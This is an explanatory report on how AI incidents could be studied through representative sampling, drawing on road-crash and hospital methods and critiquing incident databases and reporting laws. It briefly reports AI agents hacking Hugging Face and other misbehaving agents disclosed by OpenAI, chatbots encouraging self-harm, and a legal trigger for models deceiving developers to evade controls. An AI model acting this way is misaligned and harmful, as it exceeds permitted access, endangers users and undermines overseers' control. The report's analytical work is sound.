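# Investigating a representative sample of AI incidents in depth

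## What it means to investigate a representative sample of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or a car in automated mode striking a pedestrian. The public learns about these events mostly from incident reports, which exist because somebody chose to report the event or was legally required to. To investigate a representative sample, investigators instead define a group of incidents, select some at random, reconstruct each one from digital evidence, records and interviews, and use the results to describe the whole group, including the many incidents they didn't investigate.

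A representative sample differs most visibly from a collection of reported incidents in how cases are selected. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* says that a research assistant, Sam Yoon, took key words from links that two earlier collectors had put together, searched Google for them, and opened the promising links on the first three pages of results. The collection included relevant events but excluded hypothetical and academic ones. The same page warns that the collection represents "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough to be covered in the popular or research press. It explains that no law required AI incidents to be reported, whereas US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration.

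The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, instead uses a sampling plan to choose which crashes to investigate. Its Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) selects from crashes reported by police, then sends investigators. *Updates on NHTSA's Crash Investigation Data Collection Activities* (Brophy, 2025) describes how they inspect the vehicles for crush damage and for the points where occupants hit the interior, read the event data recorder if there is one, draw a scaled diagram of the scene, and collect data on the occupants, including medical records. Even a crash that no newspaper would cover has a known chance of selection. In 2023, CISS investigated 3,997 crashes, which represented an estimated 2.55 million, or about 638 per investigated crash on average.

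### The basic terms

An invented example can introduce the terms needed to explain how one case can represent hundreds. Suppose the hospitals of one country use an AI tool to draft medical notes, and in one year 10,000 drafts contain an error that harms a patient or nearly does. Those 10,000 events are the *target population*, meaning all the events the study is meant to draw conclusions about. The hospitals log these errors, and the log is the *sampling frame*, the list investigators draw cases from. For now, we assume the log is complete.

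Of the 10,000 incidents, 1,000 are serious and 9,000 are minor. The team can investigate only 190 and cares most about the serious ones, so it randomly draws 100 serious incidents and 90 minor ones. The *inclusion probability*, the chance that a given incident is sampled, is 1 in 10 for a serious incident and 1 in 100 for a minor one. The *weight* is one divided by that probability. It is the number of incidents that each investigated case represents, which is 10 for a serious case and 100 for a minor one. The weights of the 190 cases add up to 10,000, the total number of incidents. Real studies adjust their weights further.

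Now suppose the investigators find that a doctor had signed the note without reading it in 50 of the serious cases and 9 of the minor ones. That is 59 of 190, or 31%, but the sample deliberately overrepresents serious incidents. Weighting each serious case by 10 and each minor case by 100 gives 1,400 of 10,000 incidents, or 14%. The raw share therefore overstates the problem by a factor of about two. The weighted estimate is sensitive to chance, because nine minor cases account for 900 of the 1,400. If the sample had happened to include twelve such cases instead of nine, the estimate would be 17%.

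All of this depends on every incident having an inclusion probability that is above zero and known to the team. If the hospitals had failed to log another 5,000 incidents, those incidents could not have been selected, weighting could not correct for their absence, and the 14% would describe only logged incidents. The problem is worse with a collection built from press coverage. Every event has some chance of being included, but nobody knows that chance, and it varies with how newsworthy the event was. As a result, nobody can say how many incidents each entry represents.

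Even with a perfect count of incidents, a study needs to know the *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, to calculate a rate. If the hospitals drafted 5 million notes in a year and had 10,000 incidents, the rate was 2 per thousand notes. If they drafted 20 million notes the next year and had 20,000 incidents, the rate fell to 1 per thousand even though the count doubled.

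Something like this seems to have happened with chatbots. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes up three things: how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often use does harm. Their worked case concerns conversations in which people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. In roughly 2.4 million and 4 million of these, respectively, the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to 33%. (A search of the AI Incident Database on the same question gave two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.)

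These figures are rough because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's published numbers to every chatbot on the market. The fall in the harmful share also comes almost directly from OpenAI's grading of its own models' replies. After allowing for error in each estimate, they found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. Investigators who could read a random sample of the conversations would not need to rely on OpenAI's percentages.

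### Three layers of road safety data

CISS does not stand alone. It is the middle one of three layers, and much of its value comes from the other two.

The broadest layer consists of police reports on crashes. There are many of them, but they give little detail and leave out unreported crashes. They do supply an official total, so the people who run the sample know what number its estimates have to match.

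CISS investigates a sample of crashes in depth, but the sample represents only the population its designers defined. Up to 2023, a crash qualified only if police had reported it and at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed away. A crash in which a driver knocked down a pedestrian and drove off in an undamaged car was excluded. According to Brophy, NHTSA widened the scope in 2024 to include crashes in which a pedestrian or other non-motorist was killed or suffered an injury above a set grade in the police report, and in 2025 it added motorcycle crashes on the same terms. Widening the population costs money. Each new type of crash required new variables, extra training for investigators and changes to the software. Brophy estimates that with 73 collection sites, instead of the 49 it had in 2025, CISS could cover all types of crash and about 11,000 cases a year.

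NHTSA also conducts special investigations, which are in-depth studies of cases it picks for their interest. It aims to do about 80 to 100 a year. Recent subjects include air bag anomalies, fires in electric vehicles, e-bike crashes and, since 2022, "frontovers", in which a vehicle pulling away from a stop hits a person with its front, usually at under 5 miles an hour. NHTSA also studies crashes of vehicles reported to be in automated mode at the time, so one kind of AI incident is already investigated in depth.

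Special cases have no sampling weights, so a file of fifty e-bike crashes can't be used to estimate how common such crashes are. But they cover rare crashes that a random sample would mostly miss. At the average sampling rate of one in 638, a type of crash that happens a hundred times a year would enter the sample about once every six years. An agency that wants to understand a new hazard early therefore has to seek out cases of it.

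### The AI incident databases

Three public collections dominate the record of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how they find and define their cases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, encourages them with a leaderboard of submitters, and includes alleged harms and near harms. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, scans reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm. Its stricter definition requires that the AI system led to a listed kind of harm. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts public submissions, and covers events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

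Together, these three collections hold thousands of incidents. They are closer to a library of press cuttings about crashes than to any layer of the road system. They lack the breadth and official standing of police files, and their entries gather what others have published about an event, whereas a special investigation would collect its own evidence. They are still useful for learning what can go wrong and for setting a minimum on the true number of incidents.

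Developers report some incidents voluntarily. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one set of these reports. In this case, the company that built the models also decides which incidents to disclose and how much detail to give.

### The legal duties to report

Legislators have introduced some compulsory incident reporting since the AI Incident Database described a field without it. The table shows the three most important laws as they stood on 5 December 2026.

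| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
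| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The European entry says "probably" because the start date of Article 73 has to be inferred. The article covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components of products. The implementation timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives no separate date for the article, which suggests that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But a 2026 amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems themselves, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for those embedded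 in regulated products. Until those rules apply, the Article 73 reporting duty covers few or no systems. A separate duty, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The chapter containing that article has applied since August 2025.

California's law covers developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues list four events that trigger it. The first three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises and does harm, and a developer's loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The fourth can count before anyone is harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed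 to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53's narrow scope became clear within the law's first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under its triggers, a break-in that injures nobody and falls short of catastrophe qualifies only if the model also deceived its developer. OpenAI then asked the state for a stronger law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

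New York's version is not yet in force, but developers can already register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the statute, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the state office only has to review what developers send. The reports are exempt from public records law. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, but the section does not require the office to publish it.

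This is reasonable as a warning system, which is what the legislators intended. The findings in AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) justify reporting as a way to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". But a researcher would learn very little from such reporting about how often AI systems do harm, or why.

The reporting laws may expand. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends expanded incident reporting, which the legislature has not yet enacted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

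### The missing layers

AI lacks a broad official record comparable to the road system's. Under the European duties, reports go to different parts of the EU system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. The American laws cover only a handful of developers. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones, so most AI systems in use worldwide were not covered by any reporting scheme. Near misses are even less well covered. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI, though mature high-risk industries record them routinely.

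AI companies probably have the closest thing to police records of AI incidents. They run automated classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs, send flagged exchanges for slower, more thorough checks, and review their logs from time to time. But even these records are incomplete. An analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that 38.3% were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

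AI also lacks the middle layer of sampled investigations. Sidhu and colleagues review two kinds of incident analysis, reconstructing the causes of a single event and searching for patterns across a database, but describe no study that selects incidents by a sampling plan and then investigates each one. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, since a company could run such a study on its own logs and never publish it. CISS draws its cases from police reports and can check them against a police total. AI incidents have no such official record, so an outside team would first have to build its own sampling frame before drawing any cases.

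## What AI incident reports leave out

AI incidents have no official record, so people studying how AI systems do harm usually start with public databases. Several obstacles can keep an event out of these databases, and some kinds of harm are far more likely to be included than others.

### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from a harm to an incident database as a funnel with six stages. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of an AI system, and a record of it must exist and survive. The record must then reach a person who will report it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit that database's definition of an incident.

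An accident in which a robotaxi injures a pedestrian on a busy street has a good chance of getting through every stage of reporting. There are witnesses, the car has cameras, and anyone can see that nobody was driving. Harm is less likely to be reported in one of the examples Mengesha and colleagues give, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Rejected applicants know only that the lender turned them down. None of them has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

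Some invented rates show how quickly the two cases diverge.

| Stage | Injuries by robotaxis | Loans wrongly refused by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 90% | 10% |
| A record exists and survives | 100% | 50% |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 50% | 5% |
| A database picks up the report | 50% | 20% |
| The event fits the database's definition | 100% | 100% |
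| **Share of harms that become entries** | **22.5%** | **0.01%** |

Each percentage is a share of the events that passed the stage before, so the overall share is the product of all six. If there were 1,000 injuries and 100,000 wrongly refused loans in a year, the database would gain 225 entries about injuries and 10 about loans. A reader would think injuries were more than 20 times as common as refusals, when refusals were actually 100 times as common. Even if each of the six stages let through 80% of events, only 26% would reach the database.

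Databases can also count the same harm more than once. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window. An article about a lawsuit filed months after a death may therefore create a second incident record.

### What a raw count measures

For the entries a database gains in a year, the three things that a raw count mixes up multiply together:

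entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that become entries

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 1,000 does harm, and one harm in 10,000 is entered in an incident database, which therefore gains 10 entries. If it gains 20 the next year, the chatbot may have become twice as harmful, use may have doubled, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of harms. The count would also reach 20 if use tripled, harm per conversation halved and the share of harms reported rose by a third.

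Comparing two years helps if reporting habits stay the same, because the last factor then cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers partly for this reason. But reporting habits change. A prominent lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases, and a type of mistake that made headlines in 2023 may be too ordinary to report two years later.

This matters for one of the more encouraging findings about AI safety. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own enforcement. It roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over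 the period. Incidents per unit of use still fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated after leaving out one or two data series.

That is a good check against a single odd source, but it can't rule out a problem that affects most of the sources at once. If the share of harms that surface had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen by 80% without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database has in fact grown, and by more than enough to outweigh the extra attention AI now receives. They call their result directional, which seems right. Use clearly grew faster than recorded incidents, but that leaves open how much safer each use became. (Measuring use is a separate difficulty, which matters again when it comes to calculating rates.)

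### Counting chatbot conversations about self-harm

Chatbots and self-harm are a clear example of the problem with counts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count harmful conversations from the AI Incident Database before estimating their number.

A language model found the matching entries and estimated how many harms each one described, since an entry may concern one person or thousands. Its estimated total was 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

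Mengesha and colleagues then read the entries. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. Of the twelve for 2025, six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies. The other three were "composite narratives", which describe a pattern rather than a single event. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented personas. Another was a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The third was a review, covering several platforms, of chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote suicide and other harms.

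The OpenAI statement and the review of personas account for the jump, but the paper doesn't divide the total between them. The OpenAI statement was also a poor match for the question, because it counted users in distress and the question was how the chatbot had replied to them. If OpenAI had published nothing that year, the harm count could have been much lower, even though its chatbot would have done just as much harm.

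The same two years look very different depending on what one counts:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harm count assigned to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Individual cases among those entries | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Individual cases, OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
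| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The individual cases are the most comparable from year to year, but there are so few of them that chance could explain much of the increase. If the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is roughly right, the AI Incident Database held one individual case for about every 670,000 of them in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that such a conversation is unlikely to enter a database unless the user comes to physical harm, so the entries can't show what the typical harmful conversation looks like.

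### How the databases are skewed

Without a complete list of incidents to compare the databases with, researchers have studied what they contain and how it got there.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and the 4,743 reports attached to them. They classified the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Big technology companies built or deployed the system in 35% of cases. This doesn't show that the database over-represents those companies, since very many people use their products.

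The way reports reach the database is better evidence of skew. Richards and colleagues point out that reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover reach the database. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors have submitted one. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions by 2026.

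So few people are involved that their interests can shape the data. Seven incidents in the 2025 set concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police systems may come from a small team of editors who submitted many of those reports. A researcher who treated the database as a representative sample might conclude that gunshot detection was an unusually dangerous use of AI.

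In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database tried to get better information from companies by tagging official responses, in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, spread over 48 incidents, but only five met the database's definition. Most of the rest recorded what victims, legislators or other people had said, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. The companies behind the five official responses said nothing specific about what they had learned.

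Reports of harm to children have a different kind of gap. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor and the rest from the two other large databases. Two members of the team coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main failure behind it. The most common harms to the child were to dignity and identity (475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation), followed by psychological harms (409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use).

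Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the harms AI does to children. A fake nude image circulating in a school has a date, victims and often a police investigation, while a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never produce anything to report. The coding probably adds to the imbalance, because each incident received only one code for individual harm, so an acute harm could hide a gradual one in the same case. Their argument about under-reporting is convincing, but they have no outside measure of harm to children, so they can't say how large the distortion is.

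### What companies disclose

Companies know about incidents that never reach the press, so their disclosures could in principle fill some of the gaps. US companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors in their filings about material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to examine which AI harms companies disclose.

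The study merged the three large incident databases into one set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types. In a check on 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so its earlier and later filings could be compared.

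In half of those 1,901 cases, the company had never disclosed the type of risk involved. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about the kind of risk that arose when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But its filings disclosed no risk like the one that arose when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

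Differences in how much each company discloses don't fully explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, and found that by chance companies would have disclosed 29% of the social harms in advance. They actually disclosed 1%. The most likely explanation is that companies disclose what might cost them money, and a harm spread across a whole society seldom gives any one person grounds to sue.

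A general warning about a type of risk is much weaker than a report of an incident. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, under 2%. The study also starts from incidents already in a public database, so it could not count harms as missed if neither the press nor the company had mentioned them.

The incidents that AI developers publish voluntarily are more specific. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). These cases are valuable because outsiders would probably never have learned of some of them otherwise. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it could choose only from those it had detected. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 19 came from a pool of 25 cases or 2,500, or whether its agents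 behaved worse in May than in August. A developer that monitored its agents poorly might detect few incidents, publish none, and look safer as a result.

Trout and colleagues describe the same problem in the enforcement figures that developers publish. A company that invests more in detection finds more violations, so its numbers rise even if its users and models behave no worse. Policy changes can distort the figures too. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared ChatGPT links discoverable, and it removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues had to exclude them.

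### What hospitals miss

Nobody has measured how many AI incidents are lost at each stage between occurring and being reported, but researchers have measured similar losses in hospitals. They can because a patient's medical record exists whether or not anyone files an incident report. Reviewers draw patients at random, read their records for signs of harm, and check how many of those harms staff reported.

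The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) randomly selected 780 of about a million patients discharged in October 2008 who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a first screening by nurses and from billing data, physicians reviewed 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) gives the answers for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14%.

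Hospital staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. Whether they reported an event depended more on its type than on its severity. They had reported every fall but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and visible, and hospitals train staff to report them, whereas an infection develops over days and can look like an ordinary complication. Anyone working from the reports alone would have greatly overestimated the importance of falls relative to catheter-related events.

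For 62% of all the events, hospital administrators thought staff hadn't seen the event as something to report, often because there was no obvious error, or because the harm was a known side effect or happened all the time. For another 25%, staff usually reported that type of event but hadn't done so in this case. So even if staff had reported every event of the types they usually reported, the share of events reported would have risen only to 38%. People who use AI every day probably make similar judgements. For example, a worker who is used to a chatbot inventing references is unlikely to report another invented reference.

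The 14% may be somewhat too low. HHS OIG asked about the events two years later, and hospitals may have lost some reports or been reluctant to hand them over. But an earlier comparison found even less reporting. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on the same patients at three large hospitals. American Medical News (2011) gives the results for 795 records. Reviewers who searched the records for predefined warning signs found 354 harmful events, automated safety indicators found 35, and the voluntary reporting systems had 4. The record review found 4 deaths, but none of the 4 events in the voluntary systems was a death.

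California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* puts the total from all three methods at 393, which makes the voluntary reports' share 1%. That total is the sum of the three methods' counts (354, 35 and 4), so either no two methods found the same event or some events were counted twice. Record reviewers can only find harm that left some trace in the record. If there was no overlap, they missed all four events that staff reported, so their count was incomplete too.

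Hospitals captured a larger share of harm events in a more recent study, but it used a broader measure. The Inspector General's office repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and surveyed hospitals about 266 of the 299 harm events it had found. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, and the status of another 16% was unclear (Advisory Board, 2025). This time, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* counted an event as captured if any of the hospital's surveillance systems had picked it up. The hospitals' own record reviews and real-time monitoring found most of the 94 captured events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The increase from 14% to 35% therefore doesn't show that staff had become better at reporting.

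Few of the captured events were then reported to the authorities. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the federal Medicare agency or a state, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. In total, 12 of the 266 events, under 5%, are known to have been reported to anyone outside the hospital. Nursing homes failed to report many serious falls, even though hospital staff had reliably reported falls internally. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation.

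These figures show that most events can go unreported even when the law requires reporting them, and the same could happen under the new AI laws in California, New York and the EU. The exact percentages don't apply to AI. Hospital staff are trained, they see the patient, and federal rules require their employer to track harm. Most people who use a chatbot have no comparable training or reporting system, so the share of AI harms that gets reported is probably even lower. But developers' automated checks may find harms that no user would report.

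### Why reports are still worth having

Hospital administrators rely on reports despite knowing about these failings. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event from the 2008 sample. Administrators at 22 of the hospitals said that under-reporting distorted their picture of patient harm, but all 34 hospitals used reports for much of their safety work. Administrators particularly valued accounts from the staff involved, which could describe the circumstances and what had gone wrong in more detail than other methods. Reports are also cheaper than reviewing records, and researchers think they capture a wider range of events. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed their policies after 5.

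Reports are also faster. A nurse can report an event the same day, but the Inspector General didn't publish its findings on reporting for patients discharged in October 2018 until July 2025, almost seven years later. Speed matters even more for AI, because developers replace models so quickly that a study this slow would describe systems hardly anyone still used.

A random sample can also easily miss rare AI failures, just as it can miss rare types of crash. Suppose a chatbot gives potentially lethal advice once in a million conversations. Investigators who read 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding an example. But if people hold 100 million conversations with the chatbot a week, it will give such advice about 100 times a week, and one complaint is enough to alert the developer.

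One well-documented case can also prove that a failure is possible, however rare or common it is. Jiao and colleagues describe an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. This case is enough, without a representative sample, to show that a false alarm can bring armed police to a child and that a school should have a person check the image first.

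An incident has to be well documented to be studied in depth, but databases also accept allegations. One of the most heavily reported incidents that Richards and colleagues studied concerned AI-generated nude images of students at a New Jersey high school in 2023. Some students and staff said they had seen the images, but the police never recovered any, which made it hard to trace who had created them. When investigators do get the evidence, they can learn a great deal from a single incident. Macrae, whom Richards and colleagues cite, studied the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation behind it. Macrae could draw on public reports by official crash investigators, but most incidents in the database have no comparable reports.

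## How road accident studies choose which crashes to investigate

The reviewers who measured harm in American hospitals drew 780 patients at random from a list of about a million who had been discharged. Crash investigators can't start with such a list, because nobody can list crashes before they happen. Police reports gradually provide one, but by then tow trucks have cleared the road, garages may have repaired the cars, and drivers have begun to forget what happened.

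A study can deal with this in two ways. It can sample times and places in advance, station a team there, and investigate the crashes that happen, as the German study GIDAS and the American study NMVCCS did. Or it can wait for the police reports, sample from them as quickly as possible, and work with the evidence that remains, as CISS, the American system described earlier, did.

### GIDAS: two shifts a day

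The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) sends teams to accidents in and around Hannover and Dresden. According to *Accident research* by BASt, the federal road research institute, the study began in 1999 as a joint venture between BASt and a research association of the car industry. The older Hannover team has investigated accidents since 1973 and has followed a sampling plan since 1984, which Pfeiffer and Schmidt describe in *Statistical and Methodological Foundations of the GIDAS Accident Survey System*.

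The plan divides each day into four six-hour shifts. In one week the team works from midnight to 6 a.m. and from noon to 6 p.m. every day, and in the next week it works the other two shifts. Over two weeks it covers every hour of every day of the week exactly once, so an accident has a one in two chance of falling within a shift, whatever its day and time. Pfeiffer and Schmidt consider this better than drawing shifts at random because it covers all parts of the year equally.

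During a shift, the team goes to the first accident with an injury that the police or rescue services report to it. Work at the scene takes about an hour, so other accidents may happen in the meantime. When the team is free again, it takes the most recent one. For example, if reports arrive at 12:10, 12:40, 1:00 and 3:00 p.m., the team works on the 12:10 accident until about 1:10, skips the 12:40 accident, and investigates the ones at 1:00 and 3:00.

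This rule gets the team to fresh scenes, but it also makes an accident's chance of selection depend on how busy the team is. On an icy morning with ten accidents, each is less likely to be selected than a single accident on a quiet Sunday. The police also tell the team about severe accidents more reliably than minor ones, so severe accidents are overrepresented in the raw data.

Pfeiffer and Schmidt suggested that a second team work in parallel during busy shifts and that investigators reconstruct missed fatal accidents afterwards. They also suggested that Hannover and Dresden work opposite shifts, so that together they would cover all four every week.

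Their description is about two decades old, and details of the plan may have changed. VUFO, the company that runs the Dresden team, mentions adjustments to the investigation methodology in 2023 in its *Newsletter 2024-2* (2024). It doesn't specify them, but says the statistical sampling plan stayed the same in 2024. The basic method is still in place. According to VUFO's *accident recording*, the team follows a sampling plan and receives police reports of injury accidents during its shifts.

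Since mid-2024, a new system at the Dresden police control centre has also alerted the team to accidents that officers first logged as harmless and later found to involve an injury. GIDAS has grown to three collection sites, according to VUFO's *GIDAS Training*. The Dresden team aims for 1,000 cases a year. It investigated 960 in 2023 and 1,023 in 2024, and expected about 1,015 in 2025, according to VUFO's *Newsletter 2025-2* (2025). A new contract, which carmakers help to fund, runs from 2026 to 2028.

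### NMVCCS: following the ambulance radio

NHTSA wanted to know what happens in the last moments before a crash. Its existing sample-based study, the predecessor of CISS, began each investigation days or even weeks after the crash, too late to establish this reliably. So from 2005 to 2007 the agency ran the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey (NMVCCS), whose researchers tried to reach each crash before the scene was cleared. *Sampling Design Used in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) explains the design.

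The survey first sampled places, using the 24 sites where the older study already had staff. NHTSA had drawn these sites from 1,195 areas covering the whole country. At five of the 24 sites, the survey also sampled a smaller area within the site each week, for example where there was too much radio traffic for researchers to follow.

It then sampled times, at most sites by drawing one six-hour strip (morning, afternoon or evening) and four days each week. That gave four "time blocks", such as noon to 6 p.m. on Tuesday. Strips and days with more crashes in the previous year were more likely to be drawn, so that researchers would spend less time waiting for a crash.

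During a block, the researchers listened to ambulance radio, or at some sites to police notifications, and drove to each crash as they heard of it until they reached one that qualified. They investigated only that crash during the block.

A crash's inclusion probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose a site had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, the afternoon strip accounts for 40% of its crashes, Tuesday has a 4 in 7 chance, and three qualifying crashes happen in the block:

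1/20 × 0.4 × 4/7 × 1/3 ≈ 1/260

The last factor is hard to determine because researchers who stop after one crash don't know how many others they would have found. Although the survey's plan began without a list of crashes, it had to take this number from the older study's records for the same year. Those records sometimes disagreed with the survey, and for some blocks they contained no qualifying crash although a researcher had investigated one. The calculation also treats all three crashes as equally likely to be selected, when the earliest is in fact more likely. NHTSA shortened the strip to 4.5 hours at some busy sites to limit this bias.

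The survey could cover only some crashes because researchers had to reach the scene in time. The target population excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when researchers didn't work, and crashes to which nobody sent an ambulance, because researchers would not normally hear of them. A crash also had to have a completed police report and involve a car or other light vehicle so damaged that it needed a tow. The police and at least one of the first three vehicles involved had to be there when the researcher arrived. The survey therefore can't be used to study crashes at 3 a.m., which more often involve alcohol or tiredness.

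NHTSA planned for about 5,000 crashes a year, with two researchers at each of 24 sites and each researcher investigating two crashes a week. From July 2005 to June 2006 it got 2,113. The outcomes of the 4,914 time blocks it sampled for that year explain the shortfall.

| What happened in the time block | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No researcher was available (holiday, illness, training) | 406 | 8% |
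| No qualifying crash occurred | 1,600 | 33% |
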